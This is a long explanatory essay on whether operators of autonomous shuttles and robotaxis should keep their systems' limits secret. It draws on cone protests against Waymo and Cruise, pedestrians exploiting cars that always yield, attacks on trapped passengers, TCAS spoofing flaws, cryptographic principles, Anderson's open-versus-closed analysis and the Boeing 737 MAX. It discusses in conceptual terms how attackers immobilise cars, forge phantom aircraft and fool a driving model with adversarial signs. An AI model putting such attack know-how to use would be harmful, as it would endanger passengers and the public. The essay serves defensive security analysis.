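The activists got the idea from a car they saw in the street. In Disconnect's *Stopping robotaxis with traffic cones*, one of them recalls seeing a cone on a disabled car during Critical Mass, a group bicycle ride. VICE's *Week of Cone* reports that they did not know whether the cone had stopped the car or someone had put it there to mark a breakdown, so they tried putting a cone on a car themselves.

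The activists stopped the cars with cones without ever finding out for certain why it worked, and the companies did not disclose the reason. The activist who spoke to VICE suspected that the cone blocked part of the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Mission Local (2023), whose reporter spent a night with the group, wrote that the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency. Waymo called the group's understanding of its cars incorrect, and neither company answered NPR's questions about the cause, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023).

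Removing the instructions would not have helped much either. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) described a TikTok video in which the group demonstrated the method. The video soon disappeared, but Disconnect directed readers to copies on Instagram and Twitter. One of the group's tweets had about 4.6 million views by the time Mission Local's reporter joined the group.

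The direct harm seems to have been small. The group stopped about ten vehicles on its busiest night, roughly one in 40, as Waymo was running about 100 cars at a time and Cruise about 300 at night. Company staff could arrive within ten minutes, and Cruise said the protests had no significant effect on its service. The activists tried to avoid cars with passengers, but at least once they failed to see a woman through the dark windows. A stalled car could also have blocked an ambulance. The city's police and fire departments had counted 55 times in six months when driverless cars got in the way of rescue operations.

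### Pedestrians and cars that always yield

Millard-Ball's 2018 article *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, as Fossa and colleagues summarise it, treats crossing the road as a game of chicken. Each side would rather go first, but both do worst if neither gives way. The game is a more formal counterpart to the IET's example of a pedestrian who walks in front of an autonomous car.

A game of chicken between a car and a pedestrian has two stable outcomes: the car goes while the pedestrian waits, or the reverse. With human drivers, the outcome depends partly on local custom and partly on the pedestrian's fear that the driver is drunk, distracted or stubborn. If the car always yields, the pedestrian's best response is to cross, so the car going first is no longer a stable outcome, and its passengers cannot insist on it.

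A pedestrian who considers being hit a million times worse than waiting ten seconds will step out in front of a car only if he thinks the chance of being hit is below one in a million. He may never think the chance is that low with a human driver, but he might come to think so with a driverless car. Millard-Ball expected driverless cars to become less attractive in cities as a result, and proposed rules to discourage people from taking advantage of them.

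Companies can hardly keep this behaviour secret while advertising how safe their cars are. Keeping its limits secret could also get pedestrians killed. A shuttle travelling at 30 km/h that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 11 metres to stop. It will hit a man who steps out 8 metres ahead and stays there, even though it is programmed to yield. Publishing the stopping distance would give pedestrians a reason to wait.

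Millard-Ball's model predicts what pedestrians will do, but the evidence of what they actually do is anecdotal. The activist who spoke to VICE complained that cars which used to stop completely before crosswalks had started to creep into them. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes Waymo's cars as more aggressive than before, though still very cautious at crosswalks. A pedestrian who learned how the cars behaved a few years ago may therefore be relying on outdated information.

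### Passengers trapped by the stopping rule

Griffith reports in *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*, a New York Times article from March 2026, that people have used the stopping rule to harass and threaten passengers. These cases contradict one reason Fossa and colleagues give for setting pedestrians apart from interaction attacks, which is that people who exploit a yielding car have no interest in endangering its passengers.

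In January 2026, a man in San Francisco attacked a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other people. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and said he wanted to kill them. Waymo's support staff told the passengers they would not direct the car to drive away while someone stood nearby. After about six minutes, cheering bystanders distracted the man, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave.

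In Los Angeles the previous May, five men on e-bikes surrounded another Waymo for about five minutes and demanded that the passenger open the doors. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reported another case of vandalism that left a passenger helpless.

Anyone who stands in front of one of these cars learns the rule within seconds, and Fulop's attacker may not have known it beforehand. Waymo's policy on moving the car was harder for a bystander to observe. An attacker who knew it would know that calling the company will not free the passengers while he stays close, so keeping it secret might have some value. But people deciding whether to ride at night also have a good reason to know the policy. Fulop said he would avoid Waymo at night unless it changed.

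The passenger in Los Angeles felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. Waymo called the attack on Fulop a rare occurrence. That is plausible, since the company provided 15 million trips in 2025, but a few press reports are not enough evidence to estimate how often such attacks happen.

### False aircraft on the display

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the last safeguard against mid-air collisions. It warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction such as "climb". US and EU rules require TCAS on practically every aircraft that weighs over 5,700 kg or carries more than 19 passengers, according to *On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024).

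The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) has no learned component, but it is a useful case for examining secrecy because its logic is a published standard. Manufacturers need to use the same logic so that two aircraft flying towards each other do not both climb.

The Traffic Collision Avoidance System relies on radio messages that carry no proof of who sent them. Berges, Shivakumar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Feasibility of Exploiting Traffic Collision Avoidance System Vulnerabilities*, observed that its designers had not allowed for malicious actors. Forging the signals may once have been impractical, but cheap radios and free software changed that. The researchers built an experimental generator of phantom aircraft to demonstrate the danger.

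Longo and colleagues presented further wireless attacks in 2024. CISA's January 2025 advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, warned that attackers could manipulate safety systems or stop them from working. It covers two flaws. The first can put fake aircraft on pilots' displays and may trigger unwanted resolution advisories, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-9310* (2025). The second can be fully fixed by moving to a newer system, ACAS X, or by upgrading the transponder, the radio that answers other aircraft, according to GCVE's *CVE-2024-11166*.

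Official advisories treated these attacks as confined to the laboratory. Researchers have since argued that a real attack has happened, citing public records of strange alerts near Reagan National Airport in Washington on 1 March 2025. They inferred this from flight and communications data, which is weaker evidence than catching someone with a transmitter.

An attacker needs to know the message format and how the equipment responds, so a secret standard might have delayed the first attacks. But many companies would still have needed copies, and anyone with a suitable receiver could have recorded the signals. The lasting weakness is that TCAS acts on messages it cannot authenticate. The robotaxi cases differ because the cars stopped for people who really were in the way.

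### What watching does not reveal

The people who stopped the robotaxis exploited vehicle behaviour that was visible from the street. They did not need to know an exact threshold or a rare condition in which the driving model fails. The table shows how an outsider might learn different facts about the shuttles.

| Fact about the shuttles | How an outsider could learn it |
|---|---|
| They stop for a person in the road | Watch once |
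| They wait until the person moves away | Watch for a few minutes |
| They retry a blocked manoeuvre at fixed intervals | Time a few attempts |
| They do not run in thick fog | Visit the bus stop on a foggy day |
| Their cameras miss some pedestrians in a rare combination of light and clothing | Watch for months, and be lucky |

If the model fails to detect one pedestrian in 10,000, an observer would have to watch about 30,000 encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. At 200 encounters a day, that would take 150 days, and a single failure would not be enough to identify the cause. The company's 40 shuttles might record 4,000 encounters a day in total and reach the same number in just over a week. If the company then published the exact conditions in which the model fails, an attacker would be saved months of work. The IET's warning applies much more strongly to this kind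 of information than to the rule that a shuttle stops for people.

None of these cases involves someone using a published operating limit to injure anybody. Publishing limits may be fairly harmless, or operators may have published too little for attackers to use. Such attacks may also have happened but looked like ordinary accidents.

The known cases are probably unrepresentative. The cone protesters wanted publicity, and the TCAS researchers published their work, as researchers normally do. Most of the street cases come from one city. Carlist's *Grassroots Movement Rebels Against Robotaxis In San Francisco* reports that Waymo and Cruise declined to say how often protesters had put cones on their cars, though Cruise said the number fell sharply after the commission's vote in August 2023.

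### Making known behaviour less useful to an attacker

An operator that cannot hide a behaviour can reduce what an attacker gains from it, for example by recovering faster. The self-driving taxis disabled with traffic cones stayed that way until a technician arrived, according to SFist's *Renegade Group Disabling Self Driving Cars With Orange Cones Speaks Out* (2023). If protesters put cones on ten shuttles at once, six technicians who each needed 20 minutes per vehicle would take at least 40 minutes to restart them all. A remote assistant could restart a shuttle much sooner if a passer-by removed the cone and the cameras showed a clear road.

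The company also has to notice the attack. Colledanchise suggests a monitor that raises an alarm when a robot takes too long to reach its destination, which could catch the thieves with the boxes. The time limit is probably worth keeping secret, because a thief who knew that the alarm went off after ten minutes could try to finish in nine, while a passer-by loses nothing by not knowing it. Colledanchise would go further and hide from users all the routines that defend a robot against attack.

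Anderson and Shumailov argue in *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning* that detecting attacks on a learned model is much easier than making the model resist them. They suggest that a car under attack might sound an alarm and come safely to a stop. Stopping may be right for a car that cannot trust its cameras, but it is also what the cone protesters wanted. Anderson and Shumailov themselves foresaw that delivery drivers afraid for their jobs might walk in front of robot vehicles to stop them.

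A shuttle needs a way to leave when an attacker is in front of it. If its sensors detect a clear path behind it, a remote assistant could approve reversing at walking pace. Reversing would not have helped the passenger surrounded by five men on e-bikes. In a case like that, the assistant can keep the doors locked, call the police, and tell the attackers through a loudspeaker that the cameras are recording them.

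Varying the shuttles' responses makes them harder to predict. If the overtaking car in the simulation had switched at random intervals, the attacker could not have relied on a four-second rhythm. Anderson and Shumailov also describe training copies of a model with different secret "keys", so that an input designed to fool one copy may not fool the rest. But the shuttle company would have to test every version, and testing 40 would be very expensive. The company should also never vary whether a shuttle stops for a person, because cyclists and pedestrians depend on that.

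Penalties may discourage people who plan ahead, but they would probably do little to deter someone as angry as the man who attacked Fulop's car. Waymo called the cone protests vandalism and said it would notify the police, but VICE pointed out that California's definition of vandalism requires someone to deface, damage or destroy property. A specific offence of deliberately immobilising a driverless vehicle would make such protests clearly illegal. It would need an exception for people with a good reason, such as a firefighter who puts a cone on a shuttle to stop it driving over a hose.

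## When secrecy about a design protects it

A rare weakness in the driving model is hard to spot from the kerb, so the shuttle company could keep it secret for a while. The company has to decide how much to rely on that secrecy. Cryptographers have faced the same decision since the nineteenth century. Their answer still allows some secrecy, so it is narrower than the slogan "no security through obscurity".

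### Kerckhoffs and Shannon

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. The one now known as Kerckhoffs's principle is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into the enemy's hands without causing trouble. The key does stay secret, and another requirement is that the correspondents must be able to remember it without written notes and change it whenever they like.

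Kerckhoffs objected to requiring that code books, tables and machines be kept secret. Even if no clerk betrays it, a secret code book carried by many officers could be exposed in any battle one of them fights in, so in practice only commanders-in-chief can use it. He wanted the French war ministry to accept only methods that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

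He also told a story about a coded dispatch that reached the ministry during the Russo-Turkish war. The cipher officer was away and the minister did not know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try to read the dispatch without it, which took the officer a few hours. The secret key had stopped the minister from reading a message he was entitled to read, though it would not have stopped a skilled enemy for long.

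In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon turned the principle into a mathematical assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used". Under this assumption, the enemy knows every transformation the system could apply to a message and how likely each key is, but not which key the sender chose. Shannon argued that the assumption is safe because it is pessimistic, and that if the enemy knows less, the enemy's uncertainty about the system can be treated as part of the key. He also thought the assumption realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually.

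A system with only one key provides no secrecy against anyone who knows the system, since they can undo it. Secrecy comes from the other keys the sender might have chosen, but having many keys is not enough. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet Shannon calculated that around 30 letters of intercepted English usually leave only one plausible reading. Each message sent under the same key reveals a little more of it. To reveal nothing, the sender needs as many keys as there are possible messages and must keep supplying new ones.

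### Relying on a secret and adding one

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) defend transparency in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, but they grant that hiding a well-defended system can make it harder to attack, because attackers first have to work out how it functions. They object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, because this is risky and can give the owner a false sense of security. They add that decades of experience have shown that secrecy tends to weaken designs indirectly, partly because fewer people look for flaws.

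A company that runs self-driving shuttles can tell whether secrecy is an extra protection or its only one by considering what it would do if the secret leaked. If the time limit on its alarm for late shuttles leaked, the company could change the limit from ten minutes to eight and keep operating, so secrecy was only an extra protection. But if the driving model sometimes misses wheelchair users at dusk, and the company's only precaution is keeping this secret, a leak would force it to stop running the shuttles at dusk.

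The shuttle should have stopped anyway. Hall and colleagues point out that the vulnerability is the flaw itself, not the particular attack somebody finds. A wheelchair user can encounter a shuttle at dusk with no attacker involved, and the company's silence does not help the cameras detect her.

### One guard and two gates

The same reasoning applies outside cryptography. Suppose the depot has two gates and the company can afford one guard. The company can put him on a fixed weekly timetable, or toss a coin each morning to decide which gate he covers. The table shows the share of intruders he catches if they must choose a gate before they can see where he is.

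| How the company places the guard | Intruder knows nothing | Intruder knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weekly timetable | Half | None |
| Fresh coin toss each morning | Half | Half |

The timetable works as well as the coin until somebody publishes it or an intruder watches the depot for a week, and then it stops protecting the depot. The company can publish the coin-toss rule without losing any protection, and a year of watching would not help the intruder predict tomorrow's toss. Only the result of this morning's toss has to stay secret. If the guard sells that result to a thief, the company loses one day's protection and tosses again the next morning.

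A biased coin works better when a break-in at one gate would do more damage than at the other. Suppose an intruder would do one unit of damage through gate B and three through gate A, which leads to the computers that hold the model files. If the guard chooses a gate with a fair coin, the intruder always tries gate A and gets through half the time, so the expected damage is 1.5 units per attempt. If the guard instead spends three days in four at gate A, chosen at random, the expected damage is 0.75 units at either gate (3 × ¼ at A and 1 × ¾ at B). This halves the expected damage without hiring anyone, and the company could publish the odds as long as it kept each day's choice secret.

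Choosing at random which gate to guard only works if the intruder has to pick a gate before he sees the guard. If he can see both gates from the road, he will always use the unguarded one. Catching half of all intruders is also not much use if one of them could put a bad model on 40 shuttles, and an intruder who is merely sent home will, on average, get in on his second attempt. The company still needs the locks, cards and double approvals, because randomness only makes the best use of a guard who cannot be everywhere.

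The company could use the same method to look for tampering. If technicians inspect four of the 40 shuttles each night, chosen at random, someone who has tampered with a camera has a 90% chance of escaping notice on any one night and a 48% chance of escaping it for a week. If the company instead published a rota that reached each shuttle every ten days, he could tamper with a shuttle the morning after its inspection, and no one would inspect it for the next nine nights.

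### Whether a driving model has a key

A learned weakness has no obvious equivalent of the morning coin toss. All 40 shuttles run the same driving model until the next release, so a scene that fools one will probably fool the other 39. In Shannon's terms, the fleet is close to a system with a single key. The many numbers in the model do not act as a long key, because an attacker who knows one scene that the model misreads does not need any of them.

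Kerckhoffs argued that a field cipher must resist the enemy for longer than the three or four hours that some French officers considered enough because orders soon go out of date. A message from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it matters for longer than that, and an enemy who has found a key can immediately read every later message that uses it. Similarly, someone who finds a weakness in the driving model can keep using it until the next release.

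The next release may well have the same weakness if the supplier trains it on the same data. Even with ciphers, where changing the key takes almost no effort, Kerckhoffs called the freedom to change it a deceptive advantage that armies should not count on during a long campaign.

The supplier can try to create a replaceable part by training several versions of the model with different secret "keys", as Anderson and Shumailov describe. The company could then assign versions to shuttles at random each morning. The protection this gives depends on how often an attack on one version also fools another.

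Suppose a company's shuttles run one of two versions of a system, and an attacker designs a misleading sign that fools one version and has probability *s* of fooling the other. Against a shuttle picked at random, the attacker succeeds with probability (1 + *s*)/2. That is 50% if the versions share no weaknesses, and 90% if *s* is 80%. With the same *s*, ten versions would lower the attacker's chance to 82%, and more versions could not bring it below 80%. Because every version needs its own tests, the company should measure *s* with two versions before ordering ten.

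A defence that does not depend on secrecy might be better. A second sensor of a different kind, such as lidar, could stop the shuttle for any solid object in its path, however the camera model classifies it. An attacker who reads about this rule in the annual report still has to get past it. Lidar has its own blind spots, so the combination is not perfect, but it meets Kerckhoffs's requirement better than hoping the camera's weakness stays unknown.

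### Swire's conditions for disclosure

Cryptographers usually assume that openness helps security, while soldiers learn that it helps the enemy. In 2004, the legal scholar Peter Swire set out to explain how both could be right. In a message on the Full Disclosure mailing list, he described his paper's question as how far Kerckhoffs's assumption applies beyond ciphers. According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. This gives four types, and the table adds examples from the shuttles.

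| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open Source: how the shuttles check the signature on an update | Public Domain: the shuttles stop for people |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information Sharing: a camera mount that works loose on every operator's vehicles | Military: which gate the guard is covering today |

How well secrecy protects a design depends partly on whether the attacker gets more than one try. A hidden trench works best the first time, and an army may need it only once. Secrecy does much less for firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms, because attackers can easily probe them again and again. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) highlights Swire's variable *L*, which is how much an attacker learns from each attack, and notes that he ranks his factors only as high or low. His model can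 therefore show whether a change in conditions favors secrecy or disclosure, but not by how much.

The value of disclosure also depends on who the defenders are. Disclosure does little for defenders in an army, which knows who its own people are and can order them to adopt a better defence. It helps more when there are many third-party users who can't be given orders, and there is no way to reach only the friendly ones. The shuttle company has both kinds of defender. It can tell its technicians about a fault at the morning briefing and require them to check for it. But it has no list of the town's cyclists and cannot instruct them, so it has to tell everyone anything the cyclists need to know.

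Swire says the open-source view assumes that disclosure gives attackers little help, improves the design of defences and spreads good defences to others. He thinks secrecy will often be more useful than open-source advocates claim, because in practice one or more of these assumptions fails. Disclosing the exact light and clothing that make an autonomous shuttle fail to detect a pedestrian, for example, would help attackers a great deal.

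### Probing a rule that nobody published

Attackers who can easily probe a system can defeat a secret rule even if nobody leaks it. CITP Blog's *Security by Obscurity* summarises Swire's position that secrecy is little help against such attackers and makes more sense where probing is impossible, difficult or pointless.

Suppose the company buys software that decides which visitors to search at the depot gate. The rule is secret, it never changes, and it picks out 60% of would-be saboteurs. Five saboteurs each visit once, carrying nothing. If the software's mistakes are independent, the chance that it selects all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The other 92% of the time, at least one of them gets in without a search. The group then sends that person back with the tools, and he gets in unsearched again because the rule gives the same result for the same person.

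A guard who searches one visitor in five at random catches only 20% of saboteurs, far fewer than the software appears to catch, but practice visits don't lower that rate. The company could keep the software and also randomly search one in five of the people it clears. A saboteur who passed on Monday would then have at least a one-in-five chance of being searched on Tuesday, and the company could tell everybody so.

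Probing the shuttles in the street for a rare weakness is much slower, so *L* is low and secrecy protects the design more. This doesn't hold if the attacker can experiment at home on a discarded driving computer or a copy of the model.

### Anderson's equivalence argument

Supporters of open-source software argued that publishing code helps people find and fix flaws, while opponents argued that it helps attackers find them. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson showed that under certain assumptions the two effects cancel out.

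In large programs, testers find the obvious faults first and the rare ones slowly. If fault *i* turns up at a rate *E*ᵢ, the chance that it is still undetected after *t* hours of testing is *e* to the power −*E*ᵢ*t*. When a program has many faults with different rates, and programmers fix each one as it appears, the remaining failure rate is roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on how good the code was to begin with. To get a program that fails once in 10,000 hours, developers need to test it for at least about that long.

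Suppose that hiding the design makes every fault λ times harder to find. If this slows only the attackers, the rate at which they find faults falls to *K*/(λ*t*). But if the testers also had to work without the design, their *t* hours count as only *t*/λ, so the two λs cancel and the rate is *K*/*t* again. Anderson later cited an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. The table shows how long an attacker would need on average to find a fault after 10,000 hours of testing, with λ = 5 and *K* = 1. The same formula covers the case in which the design leaks after blind testing.

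| | Attackers lack the design | Attackers have the design |
|---|---|---|
| **Testers lacked the design** | 10,000 hours | 2,000 hours |
| **Testers had the design** | 50,000 hours | 10,000 hours |

Full openness and full secrecy give the same result, 10,000 hours. An owner does best when its testers can see the whole design and attackers can see none of it, and worst when it hides the design from its testers and an attacker then obtains it. Applying the IET's rule too strictly to the operator's own staff and suppliers would move the operator towards that worst case.

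Anderson did not expect the best case to last long for a mass-market product. A few dozen insiders might test it with full access, but tens of thousands of outsiders would then test it without the code, and their work would soon outweigh the insiders'. A fleet of 40 shuttles does not have that many outside testers. Most of the useful testing happens at the supplier, whose engineers have the model, the logs and the test track. By Anderson's reasoning, secrecy about the model's internals could therefore give the company roughly a fivefold delay, which is useful as long as somebody uses the time to find and fix faults.

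### Where the equivalence breaks down

Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* assumes that there are enough faults for statistics to work, that the faults are independent and identically distributed, that people discover them at random, and that programmers fix them as soon as they are found. Anderson compared his result to a theorem in economics that every well-behaved auction raises the same revenue. Real auctions differ enormously, and the theorem is useful because designers can use it to identify which conditions to examine.

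Vendors may not fix faults promptly even in ordinary software. IBM used to fix a fault in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time somebody reported it. A driving model that misidentifies a wheelchair at dusk is harder to repair, because engineers have to retrain and retest the whole model instead of correcting a line of code. While a known fault remains unfixed, publishing its details helps attackers immediately and defenders only later.

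Faults are not always independent, either. The processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs had been around for some 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry took notice of them, although some manuals were online. The first attacks, which researchers published in late 2000, showed others where to look. Many more attacks were soon found, and Anderson judged that the technology had become largely ineffective. A misreading by a driving model could likewise be one of a group of related errors, so that publishing one example helps people find the rest. But the supplier might be able to fix the whole group with one change to its training data.

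Large numbers of rare faults favour the attacker. Anderson imagined a system with a million faults, each appearing once in a billion hours. Together they cause a failure every 1,000 hours, so an attacker needs about that long to find one. A defender who tests for a million hours will find roughly 1,000 of the faults, and has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of having removed the one the attacker found. Anderson was writing about conventional software, but the example seems to apply at least as well to a driving model, which can encounter a vast number of combinations of light, weather and people's clothing.

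This is the best theoretical support for the IET's position. The defender cannot fix every fault, so it matters whether the attacker has to spend his 1,000 hours looking for one. Publishing the conditions that trigger an unfixed fault saves him all that time. Publishing that the shuttles stop in thick fog does not, because a shuttle that is not running has no fault to exploit.

The theory has a mixed record against real data. Windows and Linux each had about 50 reported security flaws a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and so should have received far more testing and become far more reliable. Anderson supposed that better code or more effective testing had made up the difference for Linux. If so, code quality or testing effectiveness mattered more than whether the code was open, and an operator should not treat the table above as a forecast.

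### Rules that people adapt to

Hall and colleagues think that most of the security community's experience carries over to AI, but they see one difference that counts against publication. Many AI systems optimize a metric, a number that stands in for what their owners want. Goodhart's Law, an adage from economics, applies to such systems: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People who know the metric can act to score well on it, which makes the system less useful. Hall and colleagues know of no good analogue in security research, where a lock, for example, still works when everyone knows how it is built.

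They still lean towards publishing, because nobody can properly understand or check such a system if its metrics are redacted. Computer scientists study the problem as strategic classification, in which people change the information a system uses about them to get the decision they want. Whether secrecy helps depends on whether the designers accounted for this gaming.

Suppose an ambulance service uses software to decide which callers get an ambulance at once. The software scores the severity of each case from 1 to 10 from the caller's description. There are ten callers at each level, and the 40 whose true severity is 7 or more need an ambulance at once. A caller can exaggerate by up to two points, and will do so if he knows it would raise his score to the cutoff for an ambulance. The service can set the cutoff at 7, assuming that callers are honest, or at 9, assuming that they exaggerate.

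| | Line published | Line secret, callers honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Line at 7** | 20 mistakes: callers at 5 and 6 exaggerate and get ambulances they don't need | No mistakes |
| **Line at 9** | No mistakes: callers at 7 and 8 exaggerate to 9, and those at 6 can only reach 8 | 20 mistakes: callers at 7 and 8 do not get the ambulances they need |

Secrecy prevents 20 mistakes in one design and causes 20 more dangerous ones in the other. Neither apparently perfect result is safe to depend on. The secret line at 7 works until a caller posts online about what to say. The published line at 9 works only if seriously ill people exaggerate, and anyone too honest or too breathless to do so would not get an ambulance. The service would do better to base the score on something callers cannot easily adjust, such as whether the patient can finish a sentence.

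The shuttles' operating limits are different, since a cyclist gains nothing from the company by pretending the fog is thicker than it is. Goodhart's Law applies more to the tests a supplier has to pass. If a regulator publishes the ten junctions where it will test a driving model, the supplier may train the model to handle those ten and little else. The regulator could instead publish a list of 100 junctions and draw ten at random on the day. As with the guard, the rule is public and the selection is secret for one morning. The supplier can then be confident of passing only if it prepares for all 100.

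### The IET's four premises

The IET's warning applies only if adversaries do not already have the information. That may well be true of a rare weakness, as it was for 20 years with the PIN processors, but it is less likely for the general design of a model. The NCSC notes that machine learning grew out of academic research, where people share what they know, so the details of many models in operation may already be public. Under Shannon's assumption, designers should build the shuttle to stay safe even if adversaries know everything, but the assumption does not prove that adversaries know everything today.

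The warning also assumes that publication is what informs attackers. This assumption is weaker where attackers can easily probe the system, as the saboteurs showed at the depot gate. Attempts to suppress information can also fail. In February 2003, Citibank obtained an injunction against reporting of flaws in cash-machine systems that Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed at a trial. They published their attacks in the days before the hearing, and people downloaded the report more than 110,000 times.

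These arguments most strongly support the premise that knowledge of a system lets adversaries cause new failures. Anderson's rare faults and the ambulance threshold of 7 both support it, but they concern exact conditions or thresholds in a running system. Neither is a reason to hide the general limits within which the system is safe.

The last premise, that withholding does less harm than publishing, is the weakest. Anderson reported that vendors often keep quiet about flaws until publicity forces them to act. He and his colleagues once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing, and it spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame. He also observed that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than hostile outsiders. In the early 1990s, for example, students in Germany who could no longer legally watch *Star Trek* on an encrypted Sky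 channel put considerable effort into breaking the encryption. A company that gives no outsiders access gets no such scrutiny until someone attacks it.

Hall and colleagues add that people can be harmed without an attacker if they use a system where they should not. Security engineers help prevent this by stating what a system does not protect against as well as what it does. They think AI developers have done less of this. They also mention Sam Marks's suggestion that AI may resemble biosecurity more than computer security, because its vulnerabilities are similarly hard to fix. If so, the usual practice of telling the maker first and the public after the repair may not work for a driving model, since the repair could take a year or never arrive. The company would then have to take the shuttles off the road at dusk.

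## Who needs to know how the system behaves and where it fails

Suppose the shuttle company confirms its engineer's report that the driving model sometimes misses wheelchair users at dusk. The remote assistants need to know when to stop the service, the technicians need to know which cameras to check, and wheelchair users need to know that a shuttle may not have seen them. Perhaps only the regulator needs to know everything the engineers know. Each group's need justifies telling that group, but a security engineer can fairly ask whether it also justifies telling anyone else.

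### Operators and maintainers

An entry in a safety manual should state a limit, how staff can tell that the system has reached it, and what they should do then. "Do not operate in thick fog" is too vague, because a remote assistant has to guess how thick the fog must be. She can check a specific limit, such as "Stop the service when you can no longer see the second lamp post, 60 metres from the stop."

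The company can state in the manual when the shuttles must stop running without revealing where the model fails. If detection from the shuttles' cameras starts to get worse at 40 metres' visibility, the company can set the limit at 60 metres and give the lower figure only to its safety engineers. Someone who stole the manual would not learn that figure.

Staff also need to recognise when a system malfunctions within its operating limits. A shuttle might brake at the same corner every evening with nothing in its way, or two shuttles might respond differently to the same parked car. The IET recommends warnings that people can act on with minimal understanding of how the AI processes data. It also expects that supervisors of largely autonomous systems will get little practice at taking over, so they need training for abnormal conditions.

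The IET adds that people need to understand the situations where a system might not work in order to keep unusual inputs away from it or detect them. For example, an assistant who doesn't know that low sun impairs a shuttle's cameras may send the shuttle west at sunset.

Confidentiality is harder when members of the public own the machine. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' 2026 rules, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require buyers to accept an agreement confirming that they understand the system's capabilities and restrictions before they first use it. The owner's manual must explain how the vehicle will behave if a sensor is damaged, and the manufacturer must explain how it will educate second-hand buyers. Clicking "accept" is poor evidence that a buyer understands the system. A manual that thousands of private owners hold is effectively public, so the manufacturer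 should leave out anything it needs to keep confidential.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when operators do not know about an automatic function. The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was not an AI system, and Boeing did not leave out information about it for security reasons. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time, so if that sensor kept giving a false reading, MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

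Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about the system, leading the agency to omit it from its report on pilot training. A US House committee linked the omission to Boeing's wish to spare airlines the cost of simulator training.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of Lion Air flight 610 repeatedly. The pilots brought it back up more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Another crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft the night before. They cut the power to the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely, but Indonesian investigators found that their log entry did not mention cutting the power. The maintenance staff and the next crew therefore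 did not know that this had stopped MCAS.

An alert for disagreement between the two sensors also did not work on most of the fleet. Boeing's engineers discovered this in 2017, but the company did not tell airlines until after the crash.

Boeing then reminded pilots how to cut the power. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did so on 10 March 2019, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the back-up wheel by hand. They seem to have restored the power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Pilots got better information only after the first crash, and it was not enough to prevent the second because the design was still dangerous.

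Security concerns could not have justified keeping the pilots uninformed about MCAS. Airlines know who their pilots are and can train them privately, and an outsider who read about MCAS could do little without access to the aircraft. But a company with a blanket confidentiality rule could withhold information about a function for commercial reasons and claim it did so for security.

### Emergency services

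Firefighters at a crash need to recognise a driverless vehicle, keep it still, get people out and move it. In California, operators write a First Responder Interaction Plan for them. A January 2026 draft by the California DMV (2026) listed what a plan should contain, including:

- the vehicle's operating limits and how to tell whether it is driving itself;
- how to reach remote staff who can see what the vehicle is doing;
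- how to approach the vehicle, cut its power and remove it from the road;
- how to find passengers and get them out, including where not to cut;
- any unusual fire hazards.

Under the final rules that the California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must update their plans every year and answer first responders within 30 seconds. A shuttle at 30 km/h covers 250 metres in that time, so firefighters also need a way to stop one without waiting for an answer. Manufacturers must also support training for first responders, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

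Waymo's *California Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2024) shows how much a public plan reveals. Waymo wrote it for trained responders, but anyone can read it online.

| What the guide explains | What a hostile reader gains | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| How to recognise the car | Almost nothing | The car is easy to recognise anyway |
| How it reacts to police vehicles | A reason to impersonate the police | Waymo staff can speak to the people outside and to the passengers |
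| When it will not drive itself | Ways to keep it still | Standing in front of it already works |
| How to switch to manual control | The name of a procedure | Waymo has to authorise the switch and may check the caller's identity |
| How to cut the power | A way to disable it | The person has to be at the car, and Waymo can send staff |

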